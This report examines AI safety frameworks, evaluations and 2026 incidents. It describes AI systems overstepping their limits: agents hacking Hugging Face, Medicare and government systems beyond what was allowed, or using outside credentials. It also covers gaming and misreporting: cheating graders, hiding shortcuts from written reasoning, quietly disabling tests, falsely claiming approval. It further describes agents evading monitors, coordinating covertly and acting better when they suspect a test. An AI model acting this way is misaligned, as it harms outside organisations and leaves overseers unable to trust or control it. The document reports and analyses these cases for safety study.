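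In practice OpenAI did slow down. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold in mid-August. The company had also made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which Constantin reports adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI did not describe resuming frontier training, with stronger defences, until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It would probably not have taken these steps if its framework were only for show.

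OpenAI settled its standard for Critical models while Astra, a commercially valuable Critical model, was waiting for release, so it had a strong incentive to choose a standard that Astra could meet. It could have avoided doubts about its motives by writing the standard in 2025, when it wrote the halt rule.

A safety promise also depends on the people who carry it out. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

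### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and version 2 in February 2025, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers are mostly worried about advanced AI, so their conclusion is weaker evidence than the changes of wording at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it suggests that other companies retreated too.

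### What the companies promise if a rival is careless

OpenAI and Anthropic both let their obligations depend on competitors, but in nearly opposite ways.

OpenAI sets a fixed requirement but allows itself to relax it. If another developer produces a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, then judge that its own adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

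These conditions make the clause narrower than its critics sometimes imply, particularly because OpenAI must publicly acknowledge using it. But being more protective than a rival is easy if the rival has almost no protection. The main constraint is therefore the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI alone decides what "meaningfully" means in that condition.

Anthropic firmly commits to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers and research engineers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it loses its lead, even if the model is no safer by then. If instead it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make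 that case, it will delay until it matches their safety. This second promise does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make the case. Anthropic also promises "a significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts at reasonable cost, but not necessarily to delay while it does so.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The company is clearly ahead | Keeps its required safeguards | Delays until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
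| The race is close and all rivals are careful | Keeps its required safeguards | Matches their safety, delaying if necessary |
| The race is close and a rival is careless | May relax its safeguards, on conditions | Makes no promise to delay |
| The company cannot tell what rivals are doing | Keeps its required safeguards | Uses its best judgement |

The last row may matter most, because companies know little about what happens inside each other's laboratories. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation it is in. OpenAI's policy keeps its safeguards in place when it is unsure about a rival, while the same doubt can leave Anthropic without a clear duty to delay. On paper, OpenAI's clause is safer for outsiders, even though it has been criticized for longer.

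### Late and missing safety reports

A promise to test a model is hard to check if the company does not publish the results. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a safety report, which drew criticism, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. OpenAI's framework promises to publish results only for "major deployments", and its Safety Advisory Group decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model, so a missing report may not break any rule. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card is a clearer failure, because it broke a promise. Anthropic's late evaluations in its first year also clearly broke a rule.

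New laws in California and the European Union may not turn such promises into legal duties, because the document a company writes to comply with the law is not always the one that contains the promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, added in May 2026, deals with the legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also deals with legal requirements in separate compliance documents. The rule on halting development and the commitments to delay are in policies that the companies describe as their own, so a company may be able to weaken them without changing the text it shows to regulators. How much protection the law adds depends on what it requires the compliance documents to contain.

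### The case for changing the rules

The companies' best argument is that one company pausing alone may do little good and could do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's models create a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careless rival's create a 1% chance. If the careful developer stops, the total falls from about 1.1% to 1%. But its customers and some of its researchers may move to the rival, which can then build stronger models sooner. If this raises the rival's risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, the pause increases the total risk. The careful developer would also have less influence over regulation and fewer advanced models for safety research.

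The argument depends on how much a pause helps the rival, and on the pausing company being much safer than the others. If the two developers in the example were equally dangerous, stopping one would remove half the risk, and the rival would have to become twice as dangerous to cancel the benefit. Every company has reason to see itself as the careful one. OpenAI's slowdown in 2026 suggests that a leading company can stop some work for weeks and still release a leading model, though this is weak evidence about a pause of a year or more.

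The other argument is that companies wrote the early rules in 2023, when nobody knew which dangerous abilities would arrive first or how to test for them. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its staff less time to improve the tests. It also came to believe that the level of self-copying it had first worried about did not need ASL-3 protections. Holding a company to a bad rule would waste effort that could go into better ones. A company that can never revise its promises will also make fewer of them, or word them so loosely that it cannot break them.

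This defence works well for most of Anthropic's revisions, but poorly for the change to its pause promise. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and its policy had anticipated that they might not make similar commitments. Anthropic changed its estimate of whether it could bear the consequences of keeping the promise, but a promise is supposed to settle that question in advance.

### What a promise is worth if its author can rewrite it

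Critics reply that a commitment matters only when keeping it hurts the company, which is also when the company is most tempted to change it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any laboratory worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic cannot. Anthropic had presented itself as the company most willing to accept limits, so its retreat makes similar promises from others harder to believe.

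Safety promises still have some value. OpenAI defined Critical before Astra, which gave the company a reason to slow down and outsiders a way to ask whether it had. Publishing promises also lets people see when a company weakens them. Anyone can compare the versions of Anthropic's promises and read its reasons for the changes, which would be impossible if the company had only told people to trust it.

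But outsiders can see a change without being able to prevent it. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. It also promises to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its procedures. Such a review could catch a missed deadline, but removing a rule through the proper process would not count as a violation.

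The history of the frameworks therefore gives outsiders some reason to trust companies' promises about testing and publishing, but much less reason to trust their promises to stop. Companies have kept promises that delayed them by weeks, but Anthropic withdrew its broadest promise before the situation it feared arose. Anyone relying on a framework should ask how much the company would lose by complying and who could prevent it from changing the text.

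### Support for moving together

A joint pause might avoid the problems of a lone one, and both companies have moved some way towards this idea. When OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the industry would eventually need to coordinate around common safety standards, according to 凤凰网's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), a Chinese news report. Until then, he added, OpenAI would act on its own. Anthropic goes further, at least on paper. It wants outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough, and it wants countries to harmonise their rules so that they do not compete by lowering them.

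Neither company has offered to stop on a given date or at a given level of ability if the others do. Altman's statement concerned common standards, which might slow everyone down or merely let them all proceed in the same way. Anthropic's commitments come closer to a conditional pause, but the conditions are loosely defined. Anthropic would need "strong evidence" about all competitors that have a highly capable model or soon will, and its policy does not specify how strong the evidence must be or who would collect it. Anthropic also asks each developer for a "strong argument" that risk is contained, but accepts that developers may disagree about what a good one looks like.

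A workable agreement would also have to specify who takes part. Anthropic's recommendations cover "relevant" developers and would spare smaller ones unnecessary burdens, but a small company can become relevant with one good model. The agreement would also need a way to detect cheating, since a company could appear to stop training while continuing internally, and a rule for resuming training. OpenAI now believes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which could serve as such a rule. It has not specified who would impose this requirement or who could refuse permission if the documentation was poor.

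## Controlled tests of safeguards and of safety evaluations

Reviewers of a developer's safety documentation have to rely largely on test results. Some tests measure how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards against misuse. Others tempt the model to cheat, sabotage work or exceed its permissions, and measure how often it does. The leading companies' newer models have done better on both kinds of test. But they also recognise tests more often, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement carries over to real use.

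### How hard it is to defeat misuse safeguards

A refusal rate is a poor guide to how well a model resists a determined attacker, because an attacker can try again. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, 8.5% of forbidden requests got past GPT-6 Astra's own training. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Astra's other layers of defence would catch some of those successes, and OpenAI could restrict the account, but the refusal rate does not measure how long a skilled attacker would need to succeed.

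Testers can measure that effort directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025. Its red-teamers, experts who attack systems to find weaknesses, look for universal jailbreaks, general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. Finding one took them minutes on one generation of models and several hours on a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

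This is a large improvement, and it probably defeats most casual attempts. A longer attack also gives the developer more time to notice suspicious conversations and close the account. But several hours of expert work is a small obstacle for a government or a well-funded criminal group. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who could not have found it themselves, and it will keep working until the developer fixes the flaw. Every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

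AISI also found that protection varied across companies, and FAR.AI's estimates of attack costs suggest that it still did in 2026. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the task, so strong safeguards at some companies help those companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

People can get dangerous help from a model by defeating a safeguard or by making a request that the safeguard never covered. For example, a filter that nobody can jailbreak gives little protection against a class of chemistry questions that its designers forgot. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore treats coverage and adversarial robustness separately, for both cyberattacks and weapons. Coverage is whether the safeguards respond to the full range of dangerous requests, and robustness is whether they still respond when someone is trying to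 trick them.

Open-weight models need other protections, because a user who runs a model on a private computer can leave out the developer's filters. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering training data worked as a safeguard for open-weight protein models but might not last if users trained the models further.

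### Better behaviour in newer models

Anthropic tested whether its models would stay inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. It weakened the sandbox so that a good result would reflect the model's behavior rather than the strength of the barrier. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

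The fall from 39% to about 3% is too large for chance to explain in a test of any reasonable size. However, Anthropic would need around 60,000 independent runs of each model to distinguish 3.3% from 3.1% with the usual 95% confidence. The test therefore gives good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better in this setting than Mythos 5, but almost none that it behaves better than Opus 5.5.

AISI has concentrated on sabotage, because a model that undermines safety research could hide its own faults. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside a frontier AI company. A later round included continuation tests of whether a model carries on with sabotage already under way. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude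 Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI advised caution about all these results because the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour and the models were getting better at recognising tests.

The differences between companies are larger. The security start-up Gray Swan, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios. These are its three best results among the leading companies' newest models and the two worst overall:

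| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

By the peer test, a cheating rate above 50% is hard to excuse when a competitor has got below 1%. Google has models near both ends of the table, so a company's reputation is an unreliable guide to any one product. Even Astra's rate, the best in the table, would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million tasks if it held in real use.

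### How much a clean test can rule out

A model that never fails a test may still fail in use, and simple statistics can bound how often. If a model fails each run with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that it completes *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. If the true rate were higher, the model would complete all *n* runs without failing less than 5% of the time.

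When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*). Since e^(−3) is about 5%, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is a worst case, and the true failure rate may be much lower. But a model that fails on average once in every 1,000 uses still has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without a failure.

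The same rule applies to Opus 4.7's clean record on sabotage. If AISI had run the test only 100 times (an invented number), zero failures would be compatible with a true rate of 3%, the rate it measured for Opus 4.6. Testing can therefore show with fairly few runs that a model is bad, but it takes an enormous number to show that a model is very safe, and even a one-in-a-million rate of catastrophic failure could be too high.

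These figures are also optimistic, because test runs are seldom independent. A tester who runs each of 25 scenarios forty times has 1,000 runs but only 25 different situations. A model that never failed in those runs could still fail in up to about 11% of situations of the same kind. Even that limit holds only if the tester drew the 25 at random from all the situations that will arise in use, which nobody can do for a new model because people keep finding new uses for it.

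The rule also doesn't work for misuse safeguards, because it assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. An attacker searches for the rare request that gets through and then repeats it. A thousand consecutive refusals in testing are therefore weak evidence that the safeguards would withstand a patient expert for an afternoon.

### Models that recognise a test

The statistics also assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is in a test. This assumption is becoming harder to defend. In UK AISI's own testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

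The figure is less worrying than it looks. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would have anyway. It may also suspect a test during ordinary work. If a model suspected a test in 96% of tests and 95% of real tasks, its suspicion would hardly help it behave differently in the two. Souly and colleagues therefore examined both whether models distinguish tests from real use and whether they are able to.

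Anthropic has looked for signs that its models' awareness of being tested affects what they do. An investigator used interpretability tools, which help read a model's internal activity, on transcripts from an automated audit of behaviour. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the internal activity connected test awareness to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

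cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that these figures leave out the most useful information. Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, either in direction or in size. Without one, readers cannot tell how far to discount the model's good scores. Anthropic did acknowledge the problem in general terms. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and the company said this made its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

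A small experiment on a sister model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line to the start of the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

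Part of this may have an innocent explanation, which is that the extra line told Fable 5.2 what the user cared about, just as an employee might take more care after learning that a job was about honesty. But peralice also tried an ordinary programming task with flaws that nobody had planted as bait, and Fable 5.2 exploited them. Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 had cheated only about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Yet it seemed to lie, exaggerate and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The improvement was mostly in situations that a model could recognise as traps. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a developer could repeat this kind of comparison on a much larger scale.

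A clean test record can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 test runs but suspects a test in 96% of them. In the worst case, it always behaves well when it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use, so only the other 40 runs provide information about real use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.3% to about 7.5%, or from 3,000 to 75,000 failures per million uses. If the model suspected a test in 43% of runs instead, 570 useful runs would remain and the bound would be about 0.5%. The true failure rate of any real model could be well below either bound, but developers have not published the information needed to work it out.

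Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and both saw newer models behave better. They disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict the same test scores, so more tests of the same kind will not show which is right.

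Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better than it is. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Results for models from other companies were similar but less striking.

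Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault even if the model wrote that nothing was real, because a model that uses "this is only a simulation" as an excuse may also use it outside a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves more doubt, because the model may not behave as well without that suspicion.

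### Ways around test awareness

Researchers can estimate the effect of test awareness with white-box steering. They alter a model's internal activity as it runs, weakening the signals associated with being in a test, and check whether the model behaves worse. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, notes that evaluators used steering on Mythos Preview and argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do the same. Otherwise, a model that was both deceptive and aware of tests could appear harmless until its release. However, researchers can weaken only the signals they have found.

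Researchers can also study real use, where there is no test for the model to detect. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. Some agents also reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it, which suggests that a model's reasoning cannot always be taken at face value.

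With 8,600 sessions, chance alone would move a 2% rate by only about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. But the sessions came from a public collection and from Transluce's own work, so they may not represent all users. Studies of real use also detect faults only after they occur, which makes them much better suited to common faults such as exaggeration than to rare disasters, which need to be caught beforehand.

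OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and it already supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use and by running auditing agents that look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Anthropic's case for the safety of its models depends partly on tests that can give misleading results if a model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites the company's alignment assessment as one reason to think that its models have no severe, pervasive fault that the company has missed. The report also lists among its limitations that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Because the report also draws on Anthropic's training methods and monitoring, an unreliable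 assessment would weaken its conclusion without overturning it.

### What a model's written reasoning can reveal

Much of the evidence about test awareness comes from chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Monitors also read this text to catch misbehaviour. Both uses depend on the text reflecting what the model will do.

Google accidentally showed how training can break that connection. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working, but the model had partly learned to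 leave shortcuts out of it.

Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The mistake was useful because Google could compare the reasoning with what the model did. Outsiders who see only a finished model usually cannot tell whether anything similar happened during its training. In separate tests, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring when Google tempted it to, although in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading.

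Written reasoning may become less informative even without such mistakes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two warning signs: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. A model that can plan without writing can leave the plan out of its written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some design changes improved it too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. Both measures are imperfect, but the researchers concluded that more capable models will be harder to monitor this way.

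AISI's measurements support the same conclusion. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how auditing, monitoring and investigating AI systems might become harder. By December, the institute had tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. OpenAI has a commercial interest in its models seeming controllable and AISI does not, so their agreement carries some weight.

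### The gaps AISI named in October 2026

**Testing too late.** UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their models, especially because risks now arise during development. A test just before release cannot prevent harm from a model that staff have already used for weeks or that has acted on outside systems during training. AISI wants to help the industry develop better practices, which could later inform formal standards, but is not trying to impose requirements.

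**Unsafe test environments.** UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened controls on internet access, added monitoring of evaluations while they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their surroundings (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic also discovered errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security while building Mythos Preview. It judged them minor for that model but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

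**Misreading the results.** A model's false claims about what is real can tempt evaluators to excuse bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues also warned in October that such claims could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the false claim as an excuse.

Closing one of these gaps can widen another. AISI had given its agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools. Cutting that access makes a test safer but also less realistic, and so easier for a model to recognise. Testers can build an imitation of the internet instead, but this is expensive, and the imitation has to be convincing to models that already consider the possibility of a test nearly every time.

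## Reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems in 2026

Test environments had already failed before UK AISI listed these gaps. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools such as a web browser. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training broke into other organisations' computer systems. The public learned of the main cases between July and September. The first disclosure led both companies to search their old records, and outside researchers began searching too.

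### Hugging Face

The first case came out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. In July, OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198.

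The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they could all reach a server that supplied software packages. They learned to leave each other notes on it and to send internet requests through it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that sent over 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

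Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used login details already exposed on the internet and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of the company's servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected more credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from controlling part of one server to administering several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used a stranger's account on another service to store their material.

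The agents did all this to get a better test score. OpenAI says a main cause was agents looking for solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they had read that the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents noticed that they had gone too far. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then restated that the goal was a solution.

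OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet during training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the package server and it went down. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were online again. The technical flaws were new and hard to foresee, but OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting and the attack to connect what its staff had seen.

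Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not connect it to OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents inside its own network. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI realised that this was the same incident only after its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company about them. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told the public the next day.

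The known harm was modest for an intrusion this deep. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, although agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected. It shut down ExploitGym, locked away the research model's weights and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of that model. It has since restricted its sandboxes' internet access and spent more on monitoring agents' written reasoning. OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, the company already had safeguards that could detect the attack but was not using them where its models were least restrained.

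### Irregular's test networks

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs. CyberInsider reports that six runs, in three incidents going back to April, had reached real organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and find hidden text. Irregular, an outside testing firm, ran the environments. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model not meant for general release.

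Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were online. Anthropic attributed this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) describes one incident in which a model looking for a fictional company found a real one with the same name and took "several hundred rows of production data".

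These models had a better excuse than OpenAI's agents, because people had told them that nothing was real. UK AISI later found that Mythos 5 was too ready to assume its targets were simulated, which weakens that excuse. But the basic failure was human, because the models had no barrier to defeat and a network check before each test could have revealed that.

Neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected companies on Monday 27 July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and published its findings that Thursday. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*, however, reports that Anthropic had still not contacted one of the three when it published.

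### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI also searched its records and found a break-in at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An internal agent without the usual safeguards had been researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it tried the Medicare statistics portal and got in.

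The agent got the portal's server to follow its instructions without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. When the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, he also said that no personal information was believed to be involved, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The agent reached four Australian government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

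OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. It sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, so nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

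Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account, but it now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A short warning in August would have let the agency start looking for the flaw. Instead, the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the same way in. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

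### Transluce's search of public records

Outsiders can find some of this activity without a company's help. Transluce and its partners searched the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that visits a web address for a user and checks it for threats. Agents with restricted internet access had found that they could fetch pages through such a service, and each request could leave a public record. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identified about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents.

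Most of these scans were attempts to look something up. The researchers found three hacking attempts, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Each involved only a few probes, and none appears to have succeeded. The researchers linked the Data USA and Australian attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own, because the targets, methods and timing matched. The Australian probes took place on 20 and 21 June, just after the Medicare break-in, so they may belong to the same episode or to a later attempt by related agents.

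The count of 30,000 doesn't show how many agents were involved, because one agent can make thousands of requests. The evidence that agents were responsible is stronger for scans from 6 March onwards than for earlier ones. The records leave out private scans and anything agents did by other routes, so a successful break-in could be missing. Most importantly, in all three cases the agents appeared to be doing ordinary research and turned to hacking only after normal methods had failed. The same is true of the Medicare agent, so keeping hacking tests in a stronger sandbox would not have prevented these cases.

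### US government websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and accessed data from the Census Bureau. *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (CBS News, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to SEC systems. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports that the activity took place during testing. "Infiltrated" is a strong word for the activity on the SEC and Census sites, where the agents read public pages.

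The Department of Education's site was a clearer case of attempted hacking. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) drew on a second source, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to send requests. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to the site. They appeared to be working out which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to reported victims of race-related bullying, a question from a public test of web research. At one point they crudely tried to get around the site's filters, but failed. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests OpenAI's involvement but would not prove it without other evidence.

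Transluce told the department on 25 September, and a spokesperson said the department had seen no effect on its services. The researchers also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada for divorce records from the early 1900s, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the researchers did not confidently attribute these requests to the company. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, reports that former US officials warned in August, two months after the attempt on the Education site, that autonomous agents could accidentally intrude on government systems.

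### How long disclosure took

The table counts from the start of each break-in or attempt. It leaves out the SEC and Census sites because OpenAI reported only that its agents had read public information there.

| Case | Start | Notice to the affected party | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 days, after Hugging Face had already found the intrusion | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 days by OpenAI |
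| Irregular's tests (earliest incident) | April | 3 to 4 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 83 days | 97 days |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | 100 days, by Transluce | 100 days |

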